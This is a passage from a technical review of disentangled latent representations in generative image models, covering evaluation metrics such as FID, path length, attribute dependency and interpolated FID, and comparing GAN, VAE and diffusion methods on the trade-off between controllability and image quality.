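Lower mean-AD and max-AD values are better. If adding grey hair moves the glasses logit by 0.9 standard deviations and leaves 29 other attributes unchanged, mean-AD is only 0.03 but max-AD is 0.9. Reporting only the mean could therefore hide a serious side effect.

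The classifiers' outputs change with small differences in texture even when the face is the same. To measure this noise, Wu and colleagues include an unedited control group in which only the random details of hair, skin and background change.

They also found that the classifiers mix attributes. A lipstick classifier usually detected lipstick on a woman but could miss it on a man who was clearly wearing it. They therefore use the change in the logit and ignore which side of the threshold the logit falls on. Steerability depends entirely on the threshold, which is a problem for attributes like this one. An edit that adds only lipstick to a man's face might count as a failure, while one that also makes the face more feminine might count as a success.

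Attribute dependency measures changes only in attributes that have a classifier. It can miss changes to the background or the person's identity, so Wu and colleagues also measured identity with a face-recognition network.

### Path length and linear separability

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced two scores for generators without an encoder. One of them, perceptual path length, measures how much the image changes along a path between two latent codes. If a hat appears and then disappears between two bareheaded portraits, the path is longer than it needs to be, which suggests that the latent space is entangled.

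The calculation draws two random codes $z_1$ and $z_2$, picks a random point $t$ on the path between them, and generates one image there and another a tiny step $\epsilon$ further on. A perceptual distance $d$, based on a pretrained network's features and fitted to human judgements of similarity, compares the two images:

$$\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,d\big(G(z(t)),\,G(z(t+\epsilon))\big)\right].$$

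Here $G$ is the generator and $z(t)$ is the point on the path. Karras and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 and average over 100,000 samples. They divide by $\epsilon^2$ because $d$ grows with the square of the difference. For portraits, they crop the images to the face before comparing them.

A short path doesn't by itself show good control, because a generator that always produced the same face would have a path length of zero. Karras and colleagues observed path length rising slowly during training while FID improved, and concluded that better images had brought more entanglement. That is some evidence for a trade-off, although path length can also rise because the generator's images become more varied.

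Linear separability measures whether a flat boundary in the latent space divides images with an attribute from those without it. Karras and colleagues generate 200,000 images, label them with a classifier and keep the half about which the classifier is most confident. They then fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the latent code, and calculate how much uncertainty about the label $Y_i$ remains once its prediction $X_i$ is known. The score over the 40 CelebA attributes is

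$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40}H(Y_i|X_i)\Big).$$

A perfect score is 1. The score is the exponential of the summed uncertainties, so small errors raise it sharply. If each attribute were evenly split and the linear classifier were wrong 5 per cent of the time, each would contribute 0.20 nats and the score would be about 2,800. Rare attributes contribute little even if the code does not separate them at all, because an attribute present in 1 per cent of images has an entropy of only 0.06 nats.

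Good separability means that a direction in latent space is associated with the attribute, but moving along it may change other things too. For example, if all the women in the images wore lipstick and none of the men did, a boundary that perfectly separated the images by gender would also perfectly separate them by lipstick.

Neither score measures whether individual latent variables are readable. The earlier 45-degree rotation of the variables for age and head angle leaves both scores unchanged, because the same paths and boundaries still exist in the rotated space. A user could still control age by moving both variables together, if someone had found the right direction.

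### Disentangled codes that give poor control

In *Is Disentanglement enough?*, Pati and Lerch (2021) tested whether high disentanglement scores lead to good control. They used short melodies that a program composed from nine known factors, including key, scale and rhythm. Another program can read these factors directly from the notes of a generated melody, so the test did not rely on classifiers that might be wrong.

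Pati and Lerch trained VAEs with three methods that use labels to assign each factor to its own latent variable. All three reconstructed melodies with more than 90 per cent accuracy and had similar scores on MIG, SAP and a measure of modularity. For 1,024 test melodies, Pati and Lerch then moved one latent variable at a time through six values and counted which properties changed. One method, AR-VAE, changed unintended properties more often than the other two. With all three methods, moving the variable for another factor often also changed the scale.

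The cause was holes in the latent space. The encoders placed melodies with different properties in separate regions, which raised the disentanglement scores, but the decoders behaved unpredictably in the gaps between those regions. Pati and Lerch decoded 10,000 random points and measured how often each property had a valid value, such as a scale that occurs in the data. The average rate was 54 per cent for the best method, 45 per cent for the next and 24 per cent for AR-VAE.

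Control also failed in ways that counting unintended changes would not detect. In one plot for the method with 45 per cent valid values, moving the rhythm variable produced only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms, and their order differed from the encoder's. A user could change the rhythm without affecting anything else but could not predict which rhythm would come next.

The holes may be less severe for images, since a slightly wrong pixel is less noticeable than a note outside the scale. But the image decoders that Liang and colleagues trained also failed on unfamiliar combinations of perfectly separated coordinates. *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues, 2026) found that parts of the code in several music-audio models did not consistently represent what the models' designers intended.

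### FID, precision and recall

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The Inception network, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, converts each image into 2,048 features. The calculation then finds the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and the generated images ($g$):

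$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big).$$

This is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances. With a single feature, it simplifies to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2.$$

If the means are equal and real images have a standard deviation of 1, a generator with a standard deviation of 0.6 produces too little variety and scores $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$. A generator with a standard deviation of 1.4 produces too many extreme images but also scores 0.16.

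Precision and recall separate these two failures. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. In Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' 2019 version, each real image is the centre of a ball in feature space whose radius is the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts towards precision if it lies inside any of these balls. Recall uses the same procedure with the two sets swapped. The generator with a standard deviation of 0.6 would have high precision and low recall, and the one with 1.4 would have the reverse.

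A user can improve typical image quality, but reduce variety, without retraining the model. Karras and colleagues describe a technique called truncation, which does this by moving latent codes towards the average. They calculated all their FID values without it. Comparing two generators can be misleading if only one of them uses truncation.

Precision and recall largely ignore how often each kind of image occurs. In the earlier portrait example, age and hair colour matched the usual pattern in 90 per cent of real images but in only half of those from a generator that drew the two independently. All four combinations exist in the data, so precision and recall could both stay close to 1. FID does respond to the difference. If the only features were age and hair colour, each coded as −1 or 1, their correlation would be 0.8 in the real images and 0 in the generated ones, giving

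$$\text{FID}=4-2\big(\sqrt{1.8}+\sqrt{0.2}\big)\approx0.42.$$

### Pixel error and realism are different goals

Pixel error compares a reconstruction with its original, usually by averaging the squared difference over all pixels. It can't score a newly generated face, because that face has no original. FID does not measure whether each reconstruction matches its own original.

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, analysed how accuracy and realism conflict when a code has limited length. They define realism as the closeness of the distribution of outputs $\hat X$ to the distribution of real images $X$. The lowest rate that keeps the average error within $D$ and the distance between the two distributions within $P$ is

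$$R(D,P)=\min_{p(\hat x|x)} I(X;\hat X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D,\;\; d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\le P,$$

where $\Delta$ measures the error for one image and $d$ the distance between distributions. A decoder that ignored the code and output random real photographs would be perfectly realistic but very inaccurate. A decoder that minimises squared error has the opposite problem, because it outputs a blurred average.

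They prove that, for almost any measure of error, demanding perfect realism requires either a higher rate or a larger error over at least part of the range. The conflict is worst at low rates, which matters for short, readable codes. For squared error, however, they show that the cost is limited:

$$R(D,0)\le R\big(\tfrac12D,\infty\big).$$

At a given rate, perfect realism never has to more than double the squared error. A decoder can achieve this by outputting a random image from those that fit the code, instead of their blurred average. The original is also one of those images, so the original and the random image have the same expected squared distance from the average. These distances add up, so the expected squared error is twice that of the blurred average. The random images are perfectly realistic because, over many codes, they follow the same distribution as the data.

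The increase in error can be much smaller. Suppose the data are a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 and the code has a rate of 0.22 nats. The lowest possible squared error is 0.64, and the decoder that achieves it produces outputs with a standard deviation of 0.6. The data and outputs then have the same two distributions as in the FID example, so the one-feature FID is 0.16. Dividing every output by 0.6 restores the standard deviation to 1 and reduces the FID to 0, while the error rises only from 0.64 to 0.80.

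The stretched outputs would rank below the original ones in a study that reports only pixel error, but above them in one that reports only FID. So a disentangled model could have a higher pixel error than its baseline because its code records less or because its decoder was trained for realism. Comparing the two models at the same rate with the same type of decoder would help distinguish these explanations.

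### Reconstruction FID and generation FID

FID can compare real photographs with either their reconstructions (reconstruction FID, or rFID) or newly generated images (generation FID, or gFID). In a latent diffusion system, rFID tests only the autoencoder, while gFID also depends on the diffusion model that produces new codes.

In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) examined whether better reconstruction leads to better generation. They trained diffusion models of two sizes on the codes of 13 published autoencoders and measured gFID on ImageNet with and without guidance, which strengthens the influence of the requested class. The table gives the range of correlations with gFID. A positive value means autoencoders with better scores also tended to generate better images.

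| Score for the autoencoder | What it compares | Correlation with gFID |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixels, on a logarithmic scale | −0.85 to −0.78 |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure | −0.85 to −0.77 |
| LPIPS | Features from a pretrained network | −0.79 to −0.72 |
| rFID | Sets of originals and reconstructions | −0.31 to −0.04 |
| Interpolated FID | Sets of originals and decoded mixtures | 0.82 to 0.92 |

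The autoencoders that reconstructed individual photographs most accurately tended to generate the worst new images, and rFID was a poor predictor of their quality, either positively or negatively. These correlations come from models that differ in architecture, code size and training, so they do not prove that improving a given model's reconstruction would harm its generation.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two photographs whose codes contain noise. To reconstruct both accurately, the autoencoder should place their codes far apart so that the decoder never confuses them. But a diffusion model sometimes produces codes that lie between its training examples, and if the gap is wide, the decoder turns these codes into invalid images. The holes that Pati and Lerch found in their music models cause the same kind of failure.

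Interpolated FID (iFID) tests these intermediate codes directly. For each image's code $z$, the method finds a nearby code $z'$ from another image, mixes the two in equal parts and decodes the result. In its simplest form, the mixture is

$$\hat z=\frac{z+z'}{2}.$$

The iFID is the FID between the decoded mixtures and the real images. If the mixtures contain none of $z'$, iFID equals rFID. For the larger diffusion model without guidance, moving from no mixing to equal mixing raised iFID's correlation with gFID from −0.06 to 0.89.

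Xu and colleagues compared several versions of the method on the same 13 autoencoders, so the correlation for the best version may be somewhat too high. The simplest version, which averages each code with its single nearest neighbour among 50,000 images, still had correlations of about 0.8. The score can help researchers choose an autoencoder before they train a diffusion model on it.

These results affect how to read the evidence from disentangled models. A disentangling penalty that worsens reconstruction might leave generation unharmed, or even improve it by bringing the codes closer together. The results don't directly measure how much interpretability reduces generation quality, because the codes in these systems are mostly compressed images or sets of features without readable variables.

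### Faults of FID and alternatives to it

FID depends on what the Inception network learned to recognise from ImageNet, which has no category for human faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed in 2022 that FID for portraits can respond strongly to parts of the image outside the face. They also lowered FID without improving the images, by selecting generated images whose ImageNet classifications matched those of the real set. A model that uses a network trained on ImageNet may accidentally gain a similar advantage.

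The FID formula also uses only means and covariances. If FID were computed on a single feature that followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, a generator whose images had only the values −1 and 1 for that feature, equally often, would have an FID of 0.

FID also tends to be too high when there are few images. Suppose that a generator is perfect and that the statistics of the real images are known exactly. The mean of $n$ generated images still differs from the true mean by chance, which adds

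$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r)}{n}$$

to the expected score, and errors in the covariance add more. An FID from 5,000 images is therefore not comparable with one from 50,000. Using the same number for every model reduces the problem but may not remove it, because the size of the bias depends on the generator.

The reported FID also depends on the choice of checkpoint. Karras and colleagues used 50,000 images and reported the lowest FID reached during training, which may be better than the FID of the final model or a checkpoint chosen in advance.

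Several alternatives to FID were available by 2025. The kernel Inception distance, from 2018, also uses Inception features, but its estimate is not biased by sample size and does not assume that the features are Gaussian. In 2023, Stein and colleagues compared common scores with human judgements and found that FID did not reflect how realistic people considered images from diffusion models. They recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels. CMMD, from 2024, uses a similar kernel distance with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Scores based on different features have different scales, so an FID of 8 cannot be compared with a DINOv2 distance of 8.

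FID nevertheless remained in regular use. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside TAD for six models on CelebA. FactorVAE had a TAD of 0.14 and an FID of 96.3, while the paper's own flow-matching model had a TAD of 0.91 and an FID of 7.8. FID's faults are unlikely to explain such a large difference in FID. But the two models use very different generators, so the comparison cannot show how much disentangling reduced image quality in either one.

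## Structured and steerable latent spaces in GANs

Research on GANs between 2016 and 2022 offers cleaner evidence about the trade-off than comparisons between different types of model, because several groups trained nearly the same network with and without a change that gave its latent space more structure. Other groups kept a trained generator fixed and searched its latent space for directions that change one property.

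### Codes that a network can recover from the image

InfoGAN, from 2016, splits the generator's input into a short code $c$, which should become readable, and ordinary noise $z$. Its recovery network, which predicts $c$ from the generated image $x$, shares most of its layers with the discriminator. Training rewards the mutual information between $c$ and the image. That quantity is hard to compute, so training raises a lower bound instead:

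$$I(c;x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\log q(c|x)]+H(c),$$

where $q$ is the recovery network's predicted distribution and $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code. If $q$ is a bell curve of fixed width, raising the bound just means reducing the squared error of the prediction.

The reward stops the generator from ignoring $c$, but as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Disentangling GAN with One-Hot Sampling and Orthogonal Regularization*, it does not separate the factors. If two variables each mix age and head angle, as in the earlier 45-degree rotation, the image contains as much information about them as about the unmixed pair. Liu and colleagues also found that the noise can interfere with the code. In their CelebA run, one variable in InfoGAN's code began to control eyeglasses early in training but later stopped doing so. They suggest that the noise, which has around a hundred numbers compared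 with about ten in the code, can encode the same feature with a conflicting value.

InfoGAN-CR, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020, generates pairs of images that share one variable of the latent code and differ in the rest, and trains a classifier to identify the shared variable. The generator is trained to make this classification easier, which directly encourages it to give each variable a recognisable effect of its own.

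IB-GAN, which first appeared at a conference in 2021, limits how much information passes through the code. A small network converts the random input $z$ into a noisy code $r$, and the generator receives only $r$. Besides the usual GAN objective, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(z|x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(r|z)\,\|\,m(r)\big),$$

where $e$ is the small network's output distribution and $m$ a standard Gaussian. With β = 0 this is InfoGAN's objective. With β = 1 the code carried almost no information about $z$ in the experiments, and the model behaved like an ordinary GAN. The penalty resembles the beta-VAE's, but it limits information about random numbers instead of information about a photograph, so it does not push the generator towards blurred averages.

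*IB-GAN* reports the FactorVAE score on dSprites and FID on CelebA and on 3D Chairs, a set of rendered chairs.

| Model | FactorVAE score, dSprites | FID, CelebA | FID, 3D Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.61 | 129.7 | 56.2 |
| beta-VAE | 0.69 | 131.0 | 91.3 |
| FactorVAE | 0.81 | 109.7 | 44.7 |
| beta-TCVAE | 0.79 | 125.0 | 57.3 |
| GAN | 0.40 | 8.4 | 27.9 |
| InfoGAN | 0.61 | 9.3 | 25.6 |
| IB-GAN | 0.80 | 7.4 | 25.5 |

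The VAEs' decoders had the same architecture as IB-GAN's generator. On CelebA, replacing the VAE with a GAN lowered FID by about 120, while no disentangling method changed it by more than 20 among either the VAEs or the GANs. The beta-VAE's penalty worsened FID considerably on the chairs, but FactorVAE had a better FID than the plain VAE on both data sets.

The GAN results show no sign that disentanglement lowers generation quality. They don't establish an improvement either, because IB-GAN leads the plain GAN on CelebA by only one FID point, with no measure of variation between training runs. IB-GAN also has an extra network that learns the distribution of the generator's input, and the paper attributes part of the good FID to this network. A larger gap in the evidence is that the disentanglement scores come from images of white shapes, while the FIDs come from images of faces and chairs.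 On CelebA, the only evidence of disentanglement is a selection of latent traversals.

IB-GAN reached an FID of 7.4 on CelebA with a code of 15 variables. At least for images of 64 by 64 pixels, this result does not support Liu and colleagues' prediction that the short code would severely harm IB-GAN's images.

### StyleGAN's learned mapping

StyleGAN, the generator for which Karras and colleagues designed the path length and linear separability metrics, has two networks. An eight-layer mapping network converts 512 random numbers $z$ into 512 new numbers $w$, a point in an intermediate space called $\mathcal W$. A second network generates the image, starting from a fixed, learned array. At every layer of this network, $w$ sets the scale and offset of each feature map, a grid of intermediate values. The network also receives fresh noise for each pixel, which it uses for details such as the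 placement of individual hairs.

The mapping network allows $\mathcal W$ to have a different shape from the noise. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. The Gaussian noise has no gaps, so if one direction in it stood for masculinity and another for hair length, some draws would produce men with long hair, and the discriminator would learn to reject those images. To avoid them, the generator has to bend the relationship between noise and factors so that no draw lands on the missing combination. A mapping network can do this bending before the image is generated, so $\mathcal W$ can have straight directions for both factors and a gap where the combination is missing.

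The mapping can turn independent random numbers into correlated values of $w_1$ for age and $w_2$ for hair colour, which is one way to avoid the loss of 0.37 nats in the earlier example. A user can still change either value alone.

The training objective does not reward a disentangled latent space. Karras and colleagues expected one to emerge because a disentangled input should make realistic images easier to generate. They tested this on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits they collected for the study. Lower values are better in every column.

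| Generator | Mapping layers | Space measured | FID | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0 | Noise | 5.25 | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional | 8 | Noise | 4.87 | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional | 8 | $\mathcal W$ | 4.87 | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| Style-based | 0 | Noise | 5.06 | 283.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based | 2 | $\mathcal W$ | 4.43 | 217.8 | 6.25 |
| Style-based | 8 | $\mathcal W$ | 4.40 | 234.0 | 3.79 |

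Adding a mapping network improved both the images and the latent space in traditional and style-based generators. In the traditional generator, the noise space became far more entangled, but $\mathcal W$ was less entangled than the noise space had been without the mapping. This fits the idea that the mapping network does warping that the generator would otherwise have to do.

Eight layers of this size contain about 2.1 million weights, so part of the gain in FID may come from a larger network. Going from two layers to eight is more informative, because FID hardly changed while separability improved from 6.25 to 3.79, although path length got slightly worse.

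Adding pixel noise also improved both measures, lowering FID from 4.88 to 4.42 and path length from 446.2 to 200.5. The noise supplies details such as the exact position of each hair, so the latent code no longer has to encode them.

### The cost of a smoother mapping in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2, the 2019 successor, provides a closer test because its developers switched on a single training term and left the architecture alone. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, wanted a step of a given size in $\mathcal W$ to change the image by about the same amount everywhere and in every direction. Their path-length regularisation adds the penalty

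$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\big(\lVert J_w^{T}y\rVert_2-a\big)^2.$$

$J_w$ is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in $w$, $y$ is an image of random noise, and $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\lVert J_w^{T}y\rVert_2$. In a space with many dimensions, the penalty is smallest when the columns of $J_w$ are perpendicular and equally long. Penalising path length itself would favour a generator whose images do not vary.

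| Data | Regularisation | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | Off | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| FFHQ faces | On | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| LSUN cars | Off | 2.83 | 981.6 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| LSUN cars | On | 3.43 | 651.2 | 0.697 | 0.452 |

With regularisation, path length on faces fell by 22 per cent and FID stayed the same. On cars, path length fell by a third and FID rose by 21 per cent. Karras and colleagues see a trade-off between the two measures for data less structured than aligned portraits. Precision on cars rose slightly while recall fell, so the regularised generator seems to have lost variety, with no sign that typical images got worse. The researchers averaged each figure over ten calculations, but averaging reduces only the error from sampling images, and another training run might give different results.

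FID may also exaggerate the harm. Karras and colleagues compare two cat generators with the same FID of 8.53 and almost equal precision and recall. The generator with a path length of 387 drew recognisable cats more often than the one with a path length of 924. They attribute the equal FID to the Inception network's sensitivity to texture, which lets a misshapen animal with convincing fur score well.

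A redesigned and larger network more than made up for the loss in quality. The final StyleGAN2 kept the regularisation and reached an FID of 2.32 on cars, compared with 2.83 for the earlier unregularised version. The same network might have scored even lower without the penalty.

### Directions found in a finished generator

The remaining methods do not train the generator. GANSpace (Härkönen et al., 2020) samples many points in $\mathcal W$ and uses principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. A user then moves a face's $w$ along one of these directions to see what changes.

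The freedom that helps $\mathcal W$ separate factors can also cause this method to mix them. In the example of age and hair colour, suppose that $w_1$ and $w_2$ each take the values −1 and 1. Their correlation is then 0.8, and the principal components are the two diagonals, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Moving along the first component changes age and hair colour together, although $w_1$ and $w_2$ separate them perfectly.

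Closed-form factorisation (Shen and Zhou, 2021) finds latent directions from the generator's weights, without sampling images. If the first layer computes $Az+b$, moving the code $z$ by a distance $α$ along a unit vector $n$ changes the layer's output by $\alpha An$, whatever the value of $z$. The method picks the directions for which $\lVert An\rVert$ is largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of $A^{T}A$. A direction that strongly affects the first layer may not correspond to a single human concept, so someone still has to inspect and name each one.

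In the study that introduced attribute dependency, Wu and colleagues also analysed StyleSpace, whose coordinates are the individual scales that $w$ sets for the feature maps. StyleSpace is closer to the generated image than $\mathcal W$ is, and they found single channels in it that changed one local property, such as lipstick. This comes closer to one readable number per property than a direction in $\mathcal W$ does, though only a small fraction of StyleSpace's many channels have been matched to a named property.

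*Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents DisCo, which trains a set of directions and an encoder together while the generator stays fixed. DisCo starts with 64 candidate directions. It generates an image before and after a move along one direction, encodes both images, and takes the absolute difference between the two codes. Training makes these differences similar for moves along the same direction and dissimilar for moves along different directions. A further loss term encourages each move to change only one variable in the encoder's output.

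The table gives average scores over 25 runs. The last three methods used StyleGAN2 generators.

| Method | MIG, Shapes3D | DCI, Shapes3D | MIG, MPI3D | DCI, MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.434 | 0.611 | 0.099 | 0.240 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.297 | 0.478 | 0.163 | 0.241 |
| GANSpace | 0.121 | 0.284 | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| Closed-form factorisation | 0.307 | 0.525 | 0.183 | 0.318 |
| DisCo | 0.512 | 0.708 | 0.222 | 0.292 |

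DisCo scores highest in every comparison except DCI on MPI3D. Its encoder outputs 32 variables, compared with ten for FactorVAE. This difference could inflate DisCo's DCI scores but is less likely to explain its lead on MIG. These scores measure only the encoder, so the directions that edit an image, which lie in a different space, need a separate test.

Ren and colleagues compared DisCo with other methods on FFHQ, using a score that is higher when an edit changes the chosen attribute and leaves others unchanged. DisCo averaged 0.591 over four attributes, and the other methods scored between 0.517 and 0.549. DisCo's advantage came from smiling, baldness and blond hair. For youth, it scored 0.516, while an older method scored 0.627.

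### Whether a frozen generator avoids the trade-off

Ren and colleagues argue that using an already trained generator mitigates the trade-off between disentanglement and image quality. This is necessarily true for unedited images, because the same network receives the same random codes and so its FID cannot change.

Edited images have no such guarantee, because an edit can produce a code that the generator rarely or never received in training. The original StyleGAN allows style mixing, in which one $w$ controls the early layers and another the later ones, so that a new face takes its pose and glasses from one portrait and its colours from another. Without any training for this, FID worsened from 4.42 for ordinary images to 8.22 with two codes and 17.41 with four. When Karras and colleagues mixed codes in 90 per cent of the training images, FID with two codes was only 5.11, and FID for ordinary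 images was almost unchanged at 4.40. A method that freezes the generator cannot train it for edits in this way. Mixing is a more drastic edit than a small step along one direction, so adding a smile, for example, may reduce quality less.

A successful edit raises the FID of the edited images even if it doesn't reduce their quality. Suppose half of the people in the real images smile, and FID uses a single feature that is 1 for a smile and −1 otherwise. The real images then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an edit makes everyone smile, the mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation 0, so FID is 2 even if every image is flawless. Comparing the edited images with real photographs of smiling people would remove this effect.

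A frozen generator also limits what a search can find. With the same StyleGAN2 model and random seed, DisCo reached a MIG of 0.547 when it searched $\mathcal W$ and 0.242 when it searched the original noise space. Much of its success therefore depends on structure that $\mathcal W$ acquired during training. Ren and colleagues describe their generators as trained without a disentanglement term, but the standard StyleGAN2 recipe includes path-length regularisation. On data like the LSUN cars, some of the loss in image quality may therefore have occurred during training, before the search began.

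Editing a real photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it, which brings back a trade-off in reconstruction. Karras and colleagues showed that StyleGAN2 can recover its own images almost perfectly from $\mathcal W$, but that real photographs come back visibly altered. Choosing a separate $w$ for each layer gives a closer copy. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) write in *StyleGAN-XL* that this closer copy is harder to edit because the layers receive combinations unlike those in training. Another technique adjusts the generator's weights to fit the photograph, so the generator is no longer frozen.

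### What later GANs kept and dropped

Sauer and colleagues found that StyleGAN had done poorly on ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, mainly because of how it was trained. Some researchers had suspected that its design, made for controllable portraits, was too restrictive for diverse data. Sauer and colleagues kept the mapping network and style-based layers, used pretrained networks to help judge images, and tripled the size of the generator. Their model's FID at 256 by 256 pixels was 2.30, compared with 49.20 for StyleGAN2 and 3.94 for a leading diffusion model of the time. Using pretrained ImageNet classifiers can lower FID artificially, but the new model also scored best on a version of FID that uses an untrained network.

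Later StyleGAN work kept path-length regularisation only in part. StyleGAN3, the 2021 version that Sauer and colleagues built on, switches it off by default. Sauer and colleagues found that it made training unstable, so they applied it only after the first 200,000 images. They also found StyleGAN3 harder to edit than StyleGAN2. StyleGAN3's designers had accepted less control in exchange for details that move naturally with the object. Edits through StyleSpace worked better than edits through $\mathcal W$.

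By 2025, a GAN could achieve a better FID than StyleGAN2 without the features StyleGAN2 uses for control. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed ten features from StyleGAN2 at once, including the mapping network, the styles, the pixel noise and path-length regularisation. In short training runs on small FFHQ portraits, FID worsened from 7.52 to 12.46. The reduced generator also had about a quarter fewer weights, so the change cannot be attributed to any one feature. A new loss and a modern network then lowered FID to 7.05, and full training lowered it to 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

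StyleGAN's structure is therefore not necessary for good images, but the comparison does not show that it harms them, because the two models differ in almost everything else. Huang and colleagues say their model is unsuitable for direct use in editing or controllable generation. They also list techniques they left out that are known to improve FID, including the adjustment of feature maps by an outside input, which is the mechanism behind StyleGAN's styles. Diffusion models use this mechanism too, mainly to give each layer the current noise level and the requested class, which does not require an interpretable latent code.

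## Disentangled codes paired with a separate image generator

A disentangled code is usually too short to describe a whole photograph, and an ordinary VAE decoder fills the gap with blur. Since 2020, several groups have kept the short code and replaced the decoder with a generator that can invent the missing detail. Such a model computes an image as

$$x=G(c,s),$$

where $c$ is the disentangled code, often about 20 numbers, and $s$ is random noise. The code might fix the head angle and hair colour, while the noise determines where each strand of hair falls. Two images with the same $c$ and different $s$ should then show similar faces with different details.

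### Passing a VAE's code to a GAN

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation*, introduced ID-GAN, which they train in two stages. A beta-VAE first learns a code of 20 variables. They then freeze its encoder, discard its decoder and train a GAN generator that receives a code and 256 random numbers. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\log q(c\,|\,G(c,s))\big].$$

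The first term is the usual adversarial loss. The second applies the frozen encoder $q$ to the generated image and rewards the generator if the encoder recovers the original code. InfoGAN uses a reward of the same form, but it trains the recovery network together with the generator, so the meaning of each variable can change during training. In ID-GAN, the VAE fixes those meanings before the generator is trained.

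The generator trains on codes encoded from real photographs rather than sampled from the prior, so it avoids the loss of quality that occurs when a model samples correlated factors independently.

Training the encoder and generator together made the code less disentangled, with MIG on dSprites falling from 0.28 to 0.13. Lee and colleagues suggest that the discriminator uses fine details to spot fake images, which pushes the encoder to record those details instead of the main factors.

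They also compared ID-GAN with a GAN that received only noise. The table gives FID for images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data | beta-VAE | Plain GAN | ID-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 166.0 | 3.34 | 4.08 |
| 3D Chairs | 108.0 | 24.17 | 25.44 |
| Cars | 235.3 | 14.62 | 14.96 |

Replacing the VAE's decoder removed most of the beta-VAE's disadvantage, but ID-GAN's FID was still 2 to 22 per cent higher than the plain GAN's on all three data sets. Lee and colleagues report no spread for these figures, so any one of the gaps could be due to chance.

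A closer test used CelebA at 128 by 128 pixels. FID was 5.75 without the reward for recovering the code and 6.61 with it, an increase of 15 per cent. The reward also made the images follow the code much more closely. The average log-probability that the encoder gave to the original code rose from −65.84 to −10.25, or by about 2.8 nats for each of the 20 variables.

Both versions used the same frozen encoder, so any disentanglement score computed from the encoder would be the same for both. Someone who saw only that score and FID would choose the version without the reward, even though its images often did not match the code.

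### Codes that guide a diffusion model

DiffAE (Preechakul et al., 2022) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. An encoder compresses a photograph into a code, and the denoising network receives that code at every step. The training loss has no term that encourages disentanglement.

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *InfoDiffusion*, added two such terms. One rewards mutual information between the image and the code, with weight $\zeta$, and the other keeps the overall distribution of codes close to the prior. Together with the usual VAE penalty, they amount to minimising

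$$(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]+(\lambda+\zeta-1)\,D\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $D$ can be any of several measures of distance between distributions. The first term is the rate. At $\zeta=1$, the value that Wang and colleagues chose, this term disappears and only $\lambda D(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$ remains. The code can then record as much as it likes about each photograph, provided that the codes as a whole resemble the prior. Wang and colleagues report that raising $\zeta$ towards 1 improved both the images and the code, while values above 1 made training unstable.

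InfoDiffusion treats DiffAE as the special case of its method with both regularisers switched off, so the two models are nearly matched. On CelebA, the TAD, which measures how clearly single variables detect attributes, was 0.155 for DiffAE and 0.299 for InfoDiffusion. When both models drew codes from a learned distribution, FID was 22.7 for DiffAE and 22.3 for InfoDiffusion. The difference is well within the measurement error of about 2, so this comparison shows no loss of image quality.

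The benefit depended on the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.01$, DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D was 0.342, compared with 0.196 for DiffAE, but with $\lambda=0.1$ it was 0.109.

However, the two CelebA scores come from different versions of each model. Wang and colleagues used 32-variable codes to evaluate the latent space with TAD, and 256-variable codes to generate the images for FID. A longer code can give the generator more information, so the FID may not apply to the 32-variable version.

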